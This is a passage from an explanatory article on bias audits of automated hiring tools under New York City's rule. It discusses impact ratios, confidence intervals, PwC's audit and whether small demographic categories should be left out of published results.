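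As of November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found no published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict, though companies might not publish such audits. Other auditors word their verdicts differently. Wellsuited's *Model Audit Results* reports that its auditor used the four-fifths rule as a flag and "found no evidence of disparate impact", which does not certify compliance.

### Does a complete record need an interval?

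An audit of every applicant, like the lender's complete file, can omit the interval only when it is used to judge decisions already made. A court deciding whether a past hiring round at PwC was discriminatory might need only the observed ratio of 0.815.

But the city requires the audit before the employer uses the tool or continues to use it, so the audit is meant mostly to protect future applicants, for whom the interval still matters. PwC's tool had no past applicants of its own at the time of the audit. Many employers' records are also incomplete because they lack the race or sex of some applicants.

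Publishing the exact ratio for past applicants and an interval for future ones would answer both questions. For a tool that selects candidates, anyone can calculate a rough interval from the numbers the rule already requires employers to publish, as long as the employer publishes all of them and the data come from real applicants.

### Should auditors leave out small categories?

The case for leaving out small categories is that their ratios are too noisy to be useful. A reader who sees 0.789 for 17 women may accuse the employer of discrimination, although one different decision would have changed the ratio to 0.90. A small category can also distort the other ratios, because if it happens to have the highest selection rate, every other category looks worse by comparison.

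But leaving out small categories tends to hide the same groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that the 2 percent option frequently removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Applicants from these groups then cannot learn from the ratios whether the tool puts them at a disadvantage. Publishing each ratio with its interval would keep these groups visible, and readers could see from an interval of 0.44 to 1.40 that the audit had neither found discrimination nor ruled it out.

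Publishing the interval is a better policy than excluding categories. If the city keeps an exclusion, it should base it on the number of people in a category instead of their share of the data. Another of the department's examples has 168 applicants, including two categories of four people each. Each of these categories is 2.4 percent of the data, so the auditor must publish ratios for them that are practically meaningless. In an audit as large as PwC's, an auditor could leave out a category of more than 1,600 people, enough for a precise estimate.

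PwC's audit seems to contain such a case. Its table of combined categories omits women of two or more races without explanation. Subtracting the men from that racial category's total leaves at most 1,435 women, about 1.7 percent of the applicants. If all 1,435 were women, their selection rate was about 86 percent and their impact ratio was 0.99, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.01.

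For categories that really are small, an auditor can combine several years of data, as the federal Guidelines allowed. The department's first example has 41 Native American applicants. If a similar number applied each year, and the tool selected half of every group, the auditor would need a little over three years of data for an 80 percent chance of certifying a ratio of at least 0.8. The employer would have to keep the same tool throughout.
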